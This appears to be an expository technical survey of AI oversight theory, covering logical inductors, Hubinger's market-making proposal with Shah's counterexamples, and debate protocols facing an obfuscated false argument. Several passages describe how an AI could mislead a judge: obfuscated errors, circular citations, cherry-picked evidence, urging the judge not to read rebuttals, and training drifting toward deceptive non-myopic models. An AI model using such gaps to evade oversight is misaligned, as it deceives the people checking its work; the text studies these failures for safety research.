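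A trader is a program that writes out an order for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The order is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day into a number of shares to buy or sell. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices changes that number only slightly. This is required because some sentences are about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.50. A trader that bought this sentence at every price below 0.50 and sold it at every other price would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

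Let T_i be a trader's transactions on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T) be the value of T in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n), for all days n and all worlds W that D_n leaves open,

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. Suppose the market sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 by then. After that it gains 0.50 every day without end.

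A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Traders may still make a large profit, as long as it does not grow without limit.

### Two claims with incoherent prices

In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a share of φ costs 0.20 and a share of ψ costs 0.30, although it is provable that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of each for a total of 5. Once the theorem "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least 5 ahead without having to determine which claim is true.

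A slightly more detailed version shows how the prices respond. Suppose φ is the claim that some distant digit of π is even and ψ the claim that it is odd, so exactly one of them is true. Call their prices p and q. A "pair trader" orders 1 − p − q shares of each, where a negative number means a sale. At prices of 0.20 and 0.30, it buys half a share of each for a total of 0.25 and is certain to receive 0.50. At 0.70 and 0.80, it sells half a share of each for a total of 0.75 and must pay out only 0.50.

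The pair trader stops trading when p and q add up to 1, and the market maker has to find such prices. Moving the prices in the direction of the orders may not work. If the market maker adds the size of each order to the price, 0.20 and 0.30 become 0.70 and 0.80, then return to 0.20 and 0.30 on the next try.

Many pairs of prices add up to 1, and other traders narrow the choice. Suppose a "digit trader" uses some statistical pattern to estimate the probability of φ as 0.40. It orders 0.40 − p shares of φ and none of ψ. The two traders' orders now cancel out only at prices of 0.40 for φ and 0.60 for ψ. Together they have set the price of ψ, even though the digit trader has no information about ψ and the pair trader has none about digits.

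An honest debater who faces the statements A and A ⇒ F is in much the same position as the pair trader. If both statements traded at 0.90, the debater could sell a share of each for a total of 1.80. Once a refutation of F appeared, exactly one of the two shares would be worth 1, so the debater would make a profit of 0.80 without needing to know which statement was false.

### The algorithm

The algorithm must defend against infinitely many traders at once. It does this by merging them into one:

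1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program produces a valid order within its limit, the order counts, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Trader number k starts on day k.
2. **Cap their budgets.** For each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader that can lose at most b. It shrinks any order that could push the loss past b in a world that is still open, and stops the copy for good if the budget runs out.
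3. **Combine them.** The copy of trader k with budget b receives the weight 2^(−k−b), and the algorithm adds up all the weighted orders.
4. **Set the prices.** The market maker looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) on day n, whichever world turns out to be the real one.

The last step rests on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The prices of the sentences traded that day form a point in such a cube. The map takes each price, adds the size of the combined order and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

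new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered at the old prices)).

If this leaves the price of φ unchanged, the combined trader either orders no shares of φ, buys them at a price of 1 or sells them at a price of 0. It can't gain anything in any of these cases. The market maker tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds prices close enough to a point where no price changes.

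The combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 over all time, and it can never lose more than 2, the sum of each budget times its weight. If some trader exploited the market, one of its capped copies would too. The combined trader includes a fixed fraction of that copy's holdings, so its possible gains would have no limit. But they stay below 1, so no trader can exploit the market.

### What the prices learn

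Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their other results by describing a trader that could exploit any market without the property they want to prove. The simplest of these results is that every price eventually converges. If the price of a claim kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining more than 0.20 each time.

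The prices are also coherent in the limit. The price of every provable claim goes to 1, and the price of every refutable claim goes to 0. If φ implies ψ, the limiting price of ψ is at least that of φ. A computer probably cannot keep prices coherent at every moment. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) showed in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that several natural ways of assigning coherent probabilities to arithmetical sentences produce probabilities that no arithmetical formula can define. The most natural weaker version makes them definable, but a computer still cannot calculate them.

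Coherence in the limit is worth little by itself. A program could price everything at 0 and raise each claim to 1 when a proof appears, and all provable claims would end up at the right price. The more interesting result is that a logical inductor gets ahead of the proofs. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which are easy to state but take longer and longer to prove. Then

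P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows,

even if the proof of φ_n appears only long after day n. If the price kept dropping below 0.95, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 0.05 and repeat.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The theorem would support trusting an AI system's claims in the same way only if every claim in the sequence is provable, so it does not protect against a system that makes its first false claim after a perfect record.

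Logical inductors also learn how claims are related before they learn which are true. Suppose a program produces groups of seven claims, and in each group exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which. The seven prices in a group will eventually add up to about 3. If traders later refute one claim, its price falls and the others rise to keep the sum near 3.

### Claims that no trader can sort

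Obfuscated arguments raise a further problem because nobody can find a pattern in their false steps. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate such claims with digits of π that are too far out to compute in time. About one in ten of these digits should be a 7, but no efficient method can pick out a group of positions where 7s are more common.

To make this exact, let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be a sequence of claims that an efficient program can write out, each of which the deductive process eventually proves or refutes. Let t_i be 1 if φ_i is provable and 0 if not. A weighting gives each claim a number w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The weights may depend on the market's prices, but an efficient program must be able to write down the rule for them. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

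(w₁t₁ + … + w_n t_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n) → p.

So whichever claims a trader concentrates on, a share p of them turns out to be true. In that case P_n(φ_n) also approaches p.

The proof uses a trader that buys whenever the price is too low. If the market sold the claims about 7s at 0.05, a hundred shares would cost 5 and pay about 10. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share in total, so its losses stay bounded while its gains keep growing. A trader can sell in the same way when the price is too high.

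The frequency of true claims does not always converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit determines whether all the claims in a group are true or all are false. They prove that each claim's price still approaches 0.50. The tenth group has a billion claims, and the market may price each at about 0.50 even though all of them are false. An AI system that repeats one undetected mistake in many arguments could produce errors of this kind.

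### Prices and the estimator's probabilities

The estimator's probabilities in prover-estimator debate, which the prover cannot tell from the truth, have a similar property. The prover picks a subclaim after seeing them, much as a trader chooses shares after seeing the prices. The guarantee that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved differs from the one for logical inductors in several ways:

| | Estimator's probabilities | Logical inductor's prices |
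|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A prover of known size | Every polynomial-time trader |
| Accuracy | Within a chosen margin, averaged over questions | Only in the limit of an endless sequence of claims |
| Where the correct answers come from | The proof assumes them for every correction | The deductive process publishes them over time |
| Computing cost | Bounded, if each claim has few subclaims | No useful bound |

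Neither guarantee helps a judge accept a sound argument that looks like an unsound one. Suppose an AI system produces an endless series of long arguments, half for true conclusions and half for false ones, and no efficient trader can tell which is which. If the deductive process eventually settles all the conclusions, the price of each new one will approach 0.50. That price reflects what the traders can find out, but it gives a true conclusion no more credit than a false one. Barnes raised the same problem about prover-estimator debate.

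### Limits for oversight

The criterion does not constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still be a logical inductor. They also prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable claim and confidence level, a date after which the claim's price stays above that level. Such a rule would let a computer decide whether any given claim is provable, which is impossible. These theorems therefore give no guarantee to a judge who wants to know about F today. Even if F belongs to a sequence of refutable claims whose prices go to 0, F's own price can be wrong.

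The algorithm protects only loosely against exploitation. The combined trader gains less than 1 and loses at most 2 on everything else it holds, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 · 2^(k+b). For trader 20 with a budget of 1, that allows a profit of almost 6.3 million. Any list that contains all programs of 100 bits needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and trader k cannot start trading until day k. A designer could put useful traders at the front of the list, but would have to know which ones they are.

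Running time is just as serious a problem. To cap the budgets, the algorithm checks every combination of truth values that the theorems leave open for the sentences being traded. For 1,024 unrelated sentences, there are 2^1,024 combinations. Other markets in linked claims have a similar problem. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that pricing is computationally hard in a market where shares can pay out on combinations of events. It also offers an approximation, but this needs a separate routine to find the outcome on which traders hold the most shares. For claims such as "A or not B", which join two events or their negations, that routine would have to solve a hard logic problem.

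The market maker must also know how every trader would respond to every possible price, so it has to run all the traders itself. In oversight, the traders would be AI systems more powerful than the overseer. An overseer with enough computing power to simulate them all would have little need for their help.

A trader sends only orders, so the judge sees a price without reasons for it. Debate at least gives the judge a small step to check. A logical inductor also can't concentrate on one question. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Goldbach's conjecture, an old open problem about prime numbers. Their algorithm has no way to put more effort into it when somebody wants the answer.

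### Practical and bounded relatives

Garrabrant and colleagues compared logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that resembles many practical methods for combining forecasts. They did not intend logical inductors for practical use, and ten years later logical induction still serves mainly as theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions it when discussing programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will. Such a program either finds the proof in time or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could assign a price to the claim that the opponent will cooperate while the search continues.

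*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) discusses logical induction alongside a close relative that deals with decisions, the boundedly rational inductive agent, which gives each decision problem to the highest-bidding trader. The results about both are precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what traders could find out.

The most practical method related to logical induction is defensive forecasting, which predates it. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed defensive forecasting in 2005, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys the algorithms developed from it. A defensive forecaster chooses each prediction to correct its past mistakes, so that its record will look good whatever happens next. For a single yes-or-no claim, this can take very little computation. If a continuous trader would buy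 at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1, repeatedly halving the range of prices finds one at which the trader does almost nothing, and twenty steps locate that price to within a millionth.

*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses this approach to combine weak predictors into a stronger one. On every sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chooses, the algorithm's Brier score is competitive with the best that combinations of the weak predictors can achieve. If the weak predictors are reliably a little better than guessing, the algorithm's error rate also falls as fast as that of earlier methods designed for that case. It needs only one weak learning algorithm, whereas the earlier methods maintain many.

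Unlike logical induction, this algorithm runs efficiently and has guarantees for a finite number of rounds. But it competes only with combinations of the chosen predictors. It also learns from outcomes as they arrive, so an overseer would need a steady supply of claims that somebody can settle. And because it forecasts one yes-or-no outcome at a time, it has no counterpart to the pair trader, which profits from the relation between two claims without knowing which is true.

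## AI safety via market making: the proposal and its counterexamples

A logical inductor gives the judge a price without reasons, and its shares pay out only when a proof appears. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the researcher Evan Hubinger instead proposed a market in which the trader moves the price by writing arguments for the judge to read, and the judge's own opinion settles the claim. Hubinger reasoned that once the price stops moving, it shows what the judge would believe after hearing every argument. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied with examples in which the price stops at a false answer or never stops moving.

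### The protocol

The proposal uses two models and a human judge. M, the market maker, predicts the judge's final opinion. Adv, the trader, writes the arguments. For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows:

1. M states a probability that the judge will end up answering yes.
2. Adv writes the argument that it expects to change M's prediction most. It may ask M beforehand how M would respond to any text.
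3. The argument joins the record, and M makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat this until M's predictions stop changing or a set number of steps runs out.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability.

Training then gives each model a loss for every step, which is a number that the model learns to make small. M's loss depends on how well it predicted the judge's final estimate, and Adv's loss depends on how far it moved M's next prediction. With p_t for M's prediction at step t and p* for the judge's final estimate, the losses can take this form:

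M's loss = −p* ln p_t − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p_t)

Adv's loss = −|p_t − p_(t+1)|

The first is the negative logarithmic scoring rule with the judge's final probability in place of a definite outcome, so M does best by reporting p_t = p*. The last step has no next prediction, so training compares M's last prediction with either the judge's final estimate or one extra prediction from M.

Suppose M's opening prediction is 0.30. Adv's first argument raises the prediction to 0.70, a rebuttal lowers it to 0.45 and a third argument changes nothing. The judge reads all three and settles on 0.45. Adv's reward is 0.40 for the first argument, 0.25 for the rebuttal and nothing for the third. M's loss is 0.74 for the opening prediction, 0.82 for the second and 0.69 for those at 0.45. Training therefore pushes M toward predicting 0.45 before Adv has written anything.

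After training, the developers keep M and discard Adv. A user who asks a question gets M's prediction immediately. Adv is of little use by then because its goal shifts each time M learns to anticipate another of Adv's arguments.

### The market analogy

Hubinger arrived at these rules by thinking about a trader who can influence the event that a market is about. The trader places a bet, too small to affect the price, and then takes some action that changes the probability of the event. If the price is p and the action brings the probability to q, the expected return on the money is (q − p)/p for a bet on yes and (p − q)/(1 − p) for a bet on no. At a price of 0.20, three possible actions compare like this:

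| Probability after the action | Best bet | Value of the share afterwards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes, at 0.20 | 0.60 | 200% |
| 0.25 | Yes, at 0.20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0 | No, at 0.80 | 1 | 25% |

Suppose the price stays at 0.20 even though capable traders are looking for ways to profit. If somebody could raise the probability to 0.60, traders would buy in advance and drive the price up. A stable price therefore already reflects every action worth taking, including those nobody has taken yet.

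In the proposal, the event is the judge's final answer and the actions are arguments. A stable prediction from M should match what the judge would think after hearing all possible arguments for and against. Hubinger calls this a kind of reflective equilibrium, a state in which further reflection no longer changes a person's view. A real training run stops after a limited number of arguments, but one more should make little difference if M's prediction has settled by then.

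The analogy is only approximate because Adv's loss measures the absolute change in the prediction. Lowering the prediction from 0.20 to 0 therefore earns Adv four times as much as raising it to 0.25, although both moves would be equally profitable to an investor. This difference affects which arguments Adv tries first but not where the process can stop, because under both measures Adv earns nothing only if no argument moves the prediction.

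The price also measures how persuasive the arguments are rather than whether they are true. Hubinger accepts that false arguments may convince the judge more than true ones, even after the judge has heard every rebuttal.

### Buying truth from a liar

While working on the proposal, Hubinger noticed that it resembled an older idea from Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace imagines a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from an informant with a lot of evidence. The buyer can verify that each piece of evidence is real, but the informant chooses what to show and could probably make a case for either side. Paying for the truth wouldn't work, because the buyer can't recognise it.

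Grace's solution is to pay the informant each time the buyer changes their mind within an agreed period. Suppose the buyer starts out believing yes, while the evidence as a whole supports no. The informant shows some evidence for no and collects a payment, then some for yes and collects another. The buyer is now back to the wrong answer, but the informant can earn a third payment by showing the rest of the evidence. The most profitable plan therefore ends with the buyer believing what the full evidence supports, even if the informant never shows all of it.

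The buyer could cheat by privately accepting the evidence but never admitting that it changed their mind. Grace suggests that buyers commit in advance to an action or a bet that depends on their stated belief. The scheme can also handle questions about what someone should do, because the informant doesn't need to share or even understand the buyer's values.

Adv is likewise rewarded for the size of each change. But Grace's buyer can verify the evidence and only has to worry about what the informant leaves out. Adv's arguments may contain false statements or bad reasoning as well as omissions.

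### Why both models must be myopic

According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano eventually concluded that Grace's scheme could not work, because an informant who plans ahead can earn more by splitting the evidence into tiny pieces. Adv would have the same incentive if it cared about later rewards. The proposal therefore requires Adv to be myopic, meaning that it maximises its reward for the current step and ignores later steps. A myopic Adv should present everything that supports its current direction at once.

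M must also be myopic, because its predictions influence what Adv writes and therefore what the judge believes. If M planned ahead, it might steer the judge toward opinions that are easy to predict.

Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage over debate. A debater has to plan several moves ahead but must not plan beyond the debate's end, because it might then behave well during training in order to be deployed and misbehave afterwards. An overseer would have to determine how far ahead the debater plans, which Hubinger considers very difficult. In market making, the overseer only has to detect whether a model plans across several steps at all. Hubinger proposes that the judge, with M's help, inspect both models and penalise signs of such planning. Because M helps to oversee itself, its training must include many questions about oversight.

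### Open-ended questions and cross-examination

A yes-or-no answer without reasons may not be very useful, especially since M will sometimes be wrong. In the general version, M gives a probability distribution over all the answers the judge might write, much as a language model gives probabilities for possible continuations of a text. Adv is trained to change this distribution as much as possible. After training, M can generate the kind of answer it predicts a judge would write after hearing everything. Hubinger argues that this covers more positions than a debate, in which the judge hears only the two the debaters chose to defend.

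Market making keeps cross-examination from debate. Later versions of Adv can question saved copies of earlier ones, and may also inspect their internal workings. Suppose Adv tells a lie that raises M's prediction from 0.30 to 0.80. At the next step, Adv can earn 0.50 by exposing the lie and bringing the prediction back down. Once M has learned that Adv will expose such lies, they no longer move the prediction, and Adv gains nothing by telling them. This works only if the later version finds the lie, and it doesn't stop M itself from becoming deceptive, so Hubinger adds separate oversight of M.

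### How much the judge must read

In the discussion below the post, Shah objected that market making requires more of the judge than debate does. A debate judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better, whereas a judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments without trusting the model that wrote them.

Shah compared market making to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, which complexity theorists believe is much larger. A short debate transcript can represent an enormous tree of arguments, but a market-making record represents only the arguments it contains if the judge can rely on nothing else.

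Adding up a long list of numbers shows the difference. Suppose the list has about a million numbers, and each argument may state the sum of only two numbers. In a debate, the first debater states the total and the totals of the two halves. The judge checks that the halves add up, and the second debater disputes one of the two totals. After twenty halvings, a single number remains, which the judge can look up. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe Adv's claim about half of the list, so the arguments must go through about a million additions.

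With records of the same length, market making can therefore answer fewer questions than debate. Lengthening its records to make up for this increases the computation needed for training. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that every problem that debate can settle has a form of debate in which the judge examines at most on the order of log n places in the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. Doubling the size adds only a fixed number of places. Like the original PSPACE result, this assumes that the debaters play perfectly.

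### Arguments that cite prices

Hubinger replied that Adv could use M's own predictions as part of an argument. For the sum of a list, the judge would then accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because M's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

For example, M might be asked to sum the list 3, 5, 4, 8. M must give the right answer for each single number, since Adv could otherwise earn a reward by correcting it. Given those answers, the judge will accept only the argument that 3 + 5 = 8 for the first half and only the argument that 4 + 8 = 12 for the second. The only argument the judge will accept for the whole list is therefore that 8 + 12 = 20. If Adv has no profitable correction to make for any of these lists, M answers 20 immediately, and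 the judge can confirm it with one addition. The same reasoning works for a list of any length.

Shah pointed out that the judge now has to trust M on questions it can't check itself. Suppose a partly trained M gives 9 for the first half of this list. Adv can cite this answer, the judge will confirm that 9 + 12 = 21, and training will reward M for the wrong total. Hubinger suggested that training could sometimes go on to examine the smaller questions too.

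Another commenter observed that errors accumulate as the chain of citations grows. For a list of 1,024 numbers, the reasoning passes through 2,047 lists, including the whole list and the single numbers. If M has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong about each list, the chance that it is right about all of them is 13%. One wrong half makes the total wrong, so sums are fragile in the same way as the conjunctions that are difficult for prover-estimator debate.

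### The claim about every computable problem

Hubinger soon extended the argument from sums to computer programs. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) lists oversight proposals and the hardest class of problems that each can provably handle. It uses the same standard that Irving and colleagues used for debate. A proposal handles a class if, for every problem in it, the judge has some polynomial-time strategy under which an optimally trained model always answers correctly.

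| Proposal | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory |
| Market making | EXP | Those that a computer can solve in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time |
| Market making with pointers | R | All those that some program can always decide |

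The result for EXP relies on Adv being able to cite M's predictions on other questions. Suppose a program runs for a trillion steps, and the judge can check a single step but cannot follow the whole run. Adv can argue that the program is in a certain state after step 500 by citing M's prediction of the state after step 499 and showing that one step leads from that state to the next. M also answers questions about single symbols in the program's memory. Since the program's starting state is known, M must be right about step 1, then about step 2, and so on until the end.

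The judge must still be able to read the step number, but even an exponentially late step has a number short enough to write down. A trillion, for example, has only 13 digits. Pointers, which are references to texts of any length, remove this limit because the judge looks only at the small part of the text that matters for the current step. With pointers, the method can handle any program that eventually stops.

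The commenter who had warned about accumulating errors also thought that debate could reach R under the equally strong assumption that the debaters already answer all smaller questions correctly. Hubinger had tried to prove this and failed, because the guarantees for debate cover only arguments that the judge can evaluate. Still, market making's lead over other proposals was smaller than it first appeared. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* also proves that several methods without a trader reach EXP, including one that trains a model to imitate a human who can consult the model. A version of that method with pointers reaches R.

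Shah accepted that market making could solve any computable problem if the judge trusts M's predictions and training does not break down. But no real model could do exponentially long calculations, and the proofs do not show that training would find the optimal M. In the proofs, the judge can also choose a different strategy for every problem, and each strategy has to rule out every misleading argument in advance.

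### Circular and misleading arguments

The strategy for sums works because each citation refers to a shorter list. Without that rule, M's predictions can support one another in a circle. Shah gave this example:

- 8 − 5 = 2, because M answers 8 when asked for 2 + 5.
- 2 + 5 = 8, because M answers 2 when asked for 8 − 5.

Both claims are false, but each follows from the other. In an example this small, the judge would notice the errors. With much longer equations, the judge might be able to check the algebra that connects the two claims but not the claims themselves. If these are the only arguments available, M can give both wrong answers indefinitely, and Adv will never earn any reward by correcting them.

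Hubinger answered that, for any computable question, the judge can in theory always insist on citations that lead to smaller claims. Shah did not expect human judges to manage this in practice. Another participant hoped that judges would naturally prefer forward calculations. For example, if the last number in a list is 12 and M gives 143 as the sum of the rest, judges would find 155 more convincing than a total that Adv reaches by subtracting from the sum of a longer list. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to longer ones during training. But the participant admitted that this is much less natural outside mathematics, where it may be unclear which of two cases is simpler. Shah called this the main objection. It is hard to say, for instance, what the smaller versions of a question about economic policy would be.

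Circles may be rare, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and Adv needs only one that doesn't rely on a claim M gets wrong. For example, if M correctly answers 8 when asked for 3 + 5, Adv can cite this to show that 8 − 5 is 3. Shah was unsure how often this would help and wanted to see experiments, and Hubinger agreed.

Shah thought that debate handles circular arguments somewhat better. A debate shows a whole path through the argument, so the opposing debater can point out any circle that fits in the transcript. For longer circles, a commenter proposed that debaters lose part of their score each time they take a claim a level deeper. A debater whose argument never reaches a checkable claim would keep losing points and eventually lose the debate.

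M's predictions must also withstand arguments that mislead the judge. Suppose a hundred numbers add up to about 1,000. Adv reports that it picked two at random, found 20 and 30, and therefore expects a total of 2,500, but it deliberately chose two of the largest numbers. If this shifts the judge's estimate even slightly, Adv has an incentive to say it. Hubinger answered that Adv gains nothing in the long run if a later argument can undo the effect. Shah replied that this holds only if all the necessary arguments fit into the record. Hubinger then suggested that Adv could cite M's prediction that the judge should reject the misleading argument, which again requires the judge to trust M.

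A commenter named Ofer described a case in which Adv's first message persuades the judge of something false and also persuades the judge not to read the rest. M's prediction would then be perfectly stable, and no later argument could correct it.

### The coin-flip example

In all of these cases, the process at least has a stopping point. Shah also doubted that training would settle on the true answer when M and Adv both know it. Suppose, for example, that someone has flipped many coins and the question is how many landed heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but each argument can show the judge only one. The judge answers with the number of heads seen so far plus half the number of unseen coins.

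Suppose 520 of 1,000 coins landed heads and the record has room for ten arguments. The judge's estimate of the number of heads starts at 500. Each head Adv reveals raises it by 0.5 and each tail lowers it by 0.5, so the final answer lies between 495 and 505. If Adv picks coins at random, M's best opening prediction is 500.2, even though M has access to the true number, 520. Adv earns about 0.5 at each step because M can't predict whether the next coin will be a head or a tail. If M always predicted 520, Adv would earn nothing.

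More room in the record may not solve the problem, since Adv can also stay unpredictable by sometimes saying nothing. A single coin is enough to show this. Suppose it landed heads, Adv has one chance to show it, and the judge puts the probability of heads at 0.5 without seeing it. Adv's reward then depends on M's opening prediction:

| M's opening prediction | Adv shows the coin (judge ends at 1) | Adv says nothing (judge ends at 0.5) |
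|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

When M predicts 1, Adv does better by saying nothing. M then learns to predict 0.5, and Adv does better by showing the coin. They reach equilibrium only if Adv shows the coin half the time and M predicts 0.75, even though both can see that it landed heads.

Hubinger replied that an Adv that randomises so that M can't predict its arguments is not myopic in the required sense. A myopic Adv should take M as it is and choose the argument that moves M the most, without considering how its own past behaviour has shaped M's predictions. Hubinger compared this to causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence of, such as what M has learned to predict.

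This definition does not fully remove the problem. In the one-coin case, an Adv that takes M as given still prefers silence when M predicts 1. Extra steps help, because M has less reason to change its prediction when Adv stays silent if Adv can still show the coin later. If the same reasoning applies at every step, the stable opening prediction is 0.875 with two steps and 0.9995 with ten. But with 1,000 coins and ten arguments, the judge still never gets near 520. The judge could use a better strategy, such as letting Adv cite M's counts for each half of the coins, but Shah thought it unreasonable to expect judges to find such a strategy for every question.

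Shah also asked how to train an Adv that is myopic in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger proposed starting with a training method that doesn't reward planning ahead, then adding cross-examination and inspection of the models' internal workings, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work. Shah guessed that, even with unlimited data and computing power, training would not lead M to report the true number of heads. Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Shah thought one could prove that training debaters against each other reaches an equilibrium. Market making lacks this structure because Adv's arguments change the situation it will face next, and its training ignores this effect.

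Two later implementations do not settle the question. Holmes built a toy version without the training steps in 2024 (*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*). Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues prompted existing language models to play the two roles (*From Competition to Coordination*, 2025).

### Questions that take the judge too long

In the same discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked what M would do with a question that takes the judge far longer to settle than any question in training. Dai's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries and are still confused about parts of it, such as whether voting is rational and how to stop harmful ideas from spreading where speech is free.

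The result would depend on when training stops. If every training run ends after a fixed number of arguments, M learns to predict what the judge thinks at that point, which for a hard question may mostly reflect accidents of the judge's background and psychology. This would do less harm if judges stayed close to 50% until they had thought the question through, but Dai doubted that most people can do that. If training instead continues until M's predictions settle, and drops questions that take too long, M gets no training on the hard ones. It would have to generalize from the easier questions to predicting the judge's eventual opinion on the hard ones.

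Hubinger intended the second rule but could not say whether M would extend it correctly, since this depends on how neural networks generalise. Hubinger thought theoretical reasoning about which model training would favour mostly pointed to a deceptive model, or at least one that did not do what its developers intended. Hubinger hoped overseers could steer training away from such models by inspecting the model as it learned.

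Dai was especially concerned about urgent, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to join a system of government based on AI or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Judges might need thousands of times longer to reach a settled view on these than on anything in M's training. Hubinger preferred to avoid irreversible decisions until people understood more, but conceded that this might not be possible. Even if M predicted the judge's settled opinion perfectly, Hubinger was unsure that the opinion would be good.

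## What each method does with the same unfindable flaw

The disputes over market making used hidden coins and lists of numbers as examples, while the theorems about debate concern recursive arguments. To compare the methods directly, this section applies each method's published rules to the same 1,024-step argument for the false conclusion F, in which neither side can find the one false step. The calculations are new, and results from the literature are cited.

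When the judge can check only a few steps, market making and both kinds of debate treat F almost exactly like a true conclusion with an equally long argument. Logical-induction prices can distinguish F from the true conclusion if an outside fact eventually settles the claims, even if nobody finds the bad step.

### What the price of a single step reveals

Each step is true with a probability of 1,023/1,024, so 0.999 is the correct price for a share in any one of them. A trader with no further information can't profit by moving it. But the same 1,024 prices would also be correct in quite different situations:

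| How the errors are related | Chance that a given step is true | Chance that all steps are true |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false | 99.9% | 0% |
| Each step fails independently | 99.9% | 37% |
| Either all steps fail or none does | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A judge who multiplies the prices assumes the second row when the first is true. To express "exactly one is false", a market needs a way to price combinations of steps. A full joint distribution would work, but it has 2^1,024 entries. The conditional probabilities that Barnes and Christiano introduced need only one number per step. A logical inductor can supply them too. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of B given A as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A, and prove that a market in these conditional prices is also a logical inductor. The smallest addition that works is a single extra price, for a share that pays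 1 if all the steps are true.

In the formal-logic version of the argument, the step prices imply a price for F, but only when added together. If F is true, all 1,024 steps are true, and if F is false, 1,023 of them are. A bundle of one share in each step is therefore worth exactly 1,023 plus the value of one share in F. If the step prices add up to 1,023.30, the implied price of F is 0.30.

Information stored this way is very easily lost. Moving F from certainly false to certainly true changes the price of each step by less than 0.001. If the market quotes prices in whole cents, every step trades at 1.00 and the sum implies that F is certain. An error of 0.0005 in every step's price shifts the implied price of F by 0.51.

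### The two kinds of debate

In ordinary recursive debate, the honest debater has to choose ten times between two halves of the argument that look equally suspicious. It reaches the false step in one of every 1,024 debates on average, and loses the rest. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the honest debater would have to check every step to be sure of exposing the lie, which removes the whole advantage of recursion.

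The only difficulty is finding the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* assumes all-powerful debaters and proves that a judge can check a computation of 1,024 steps by reading 13 bits. One debater writes out the result of every step, and the other names a wrong step. The judge reads ten bits to identify that step and three more to check it.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can make use of what it knows. The prover answers that F is true, the estimator gives F a probability of 0, and the prover misses the opening reward. The prover then splits the argument into two halves of 512 steps. The estimator gives 50% to the case where only the first half contains an error and 50% to the case where only the second does. One half fails either way, which agrees with the probability of 0 for F, so the prover can't profit from an inconsistency. The debate moves to one of the halves, which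 now has a probability of 50%. At the next split, the estimator gives 50% to both quarters being sound and 25% to an error in each. The later rounds follow the same pattern:

| Steps in the claim under examination | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 128 | … | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator's probability | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | … | 1,023/1,024 |

All of these probabilities are correct given what anyone knows, so the dishonest prover earns nothing on average. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, an honest prover with a sound argument of the same shape can expect to earn at least 1/2,048.

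The estimator needs joint probabilities for this. If it reported the same separate probabilities and the random draw treated them as independent, both halves of the first split would come up true a quarter of the time, even though the estimator had given F a probability of zero. A prover who called that probability too low would gain a quarter of the round's stakes, and could make smaller gains the same way at every later split. Over ten splits, these gains add up to almost exactly 1/2,048, so a lying prover would gain about as much as an honest one is guaranteed.

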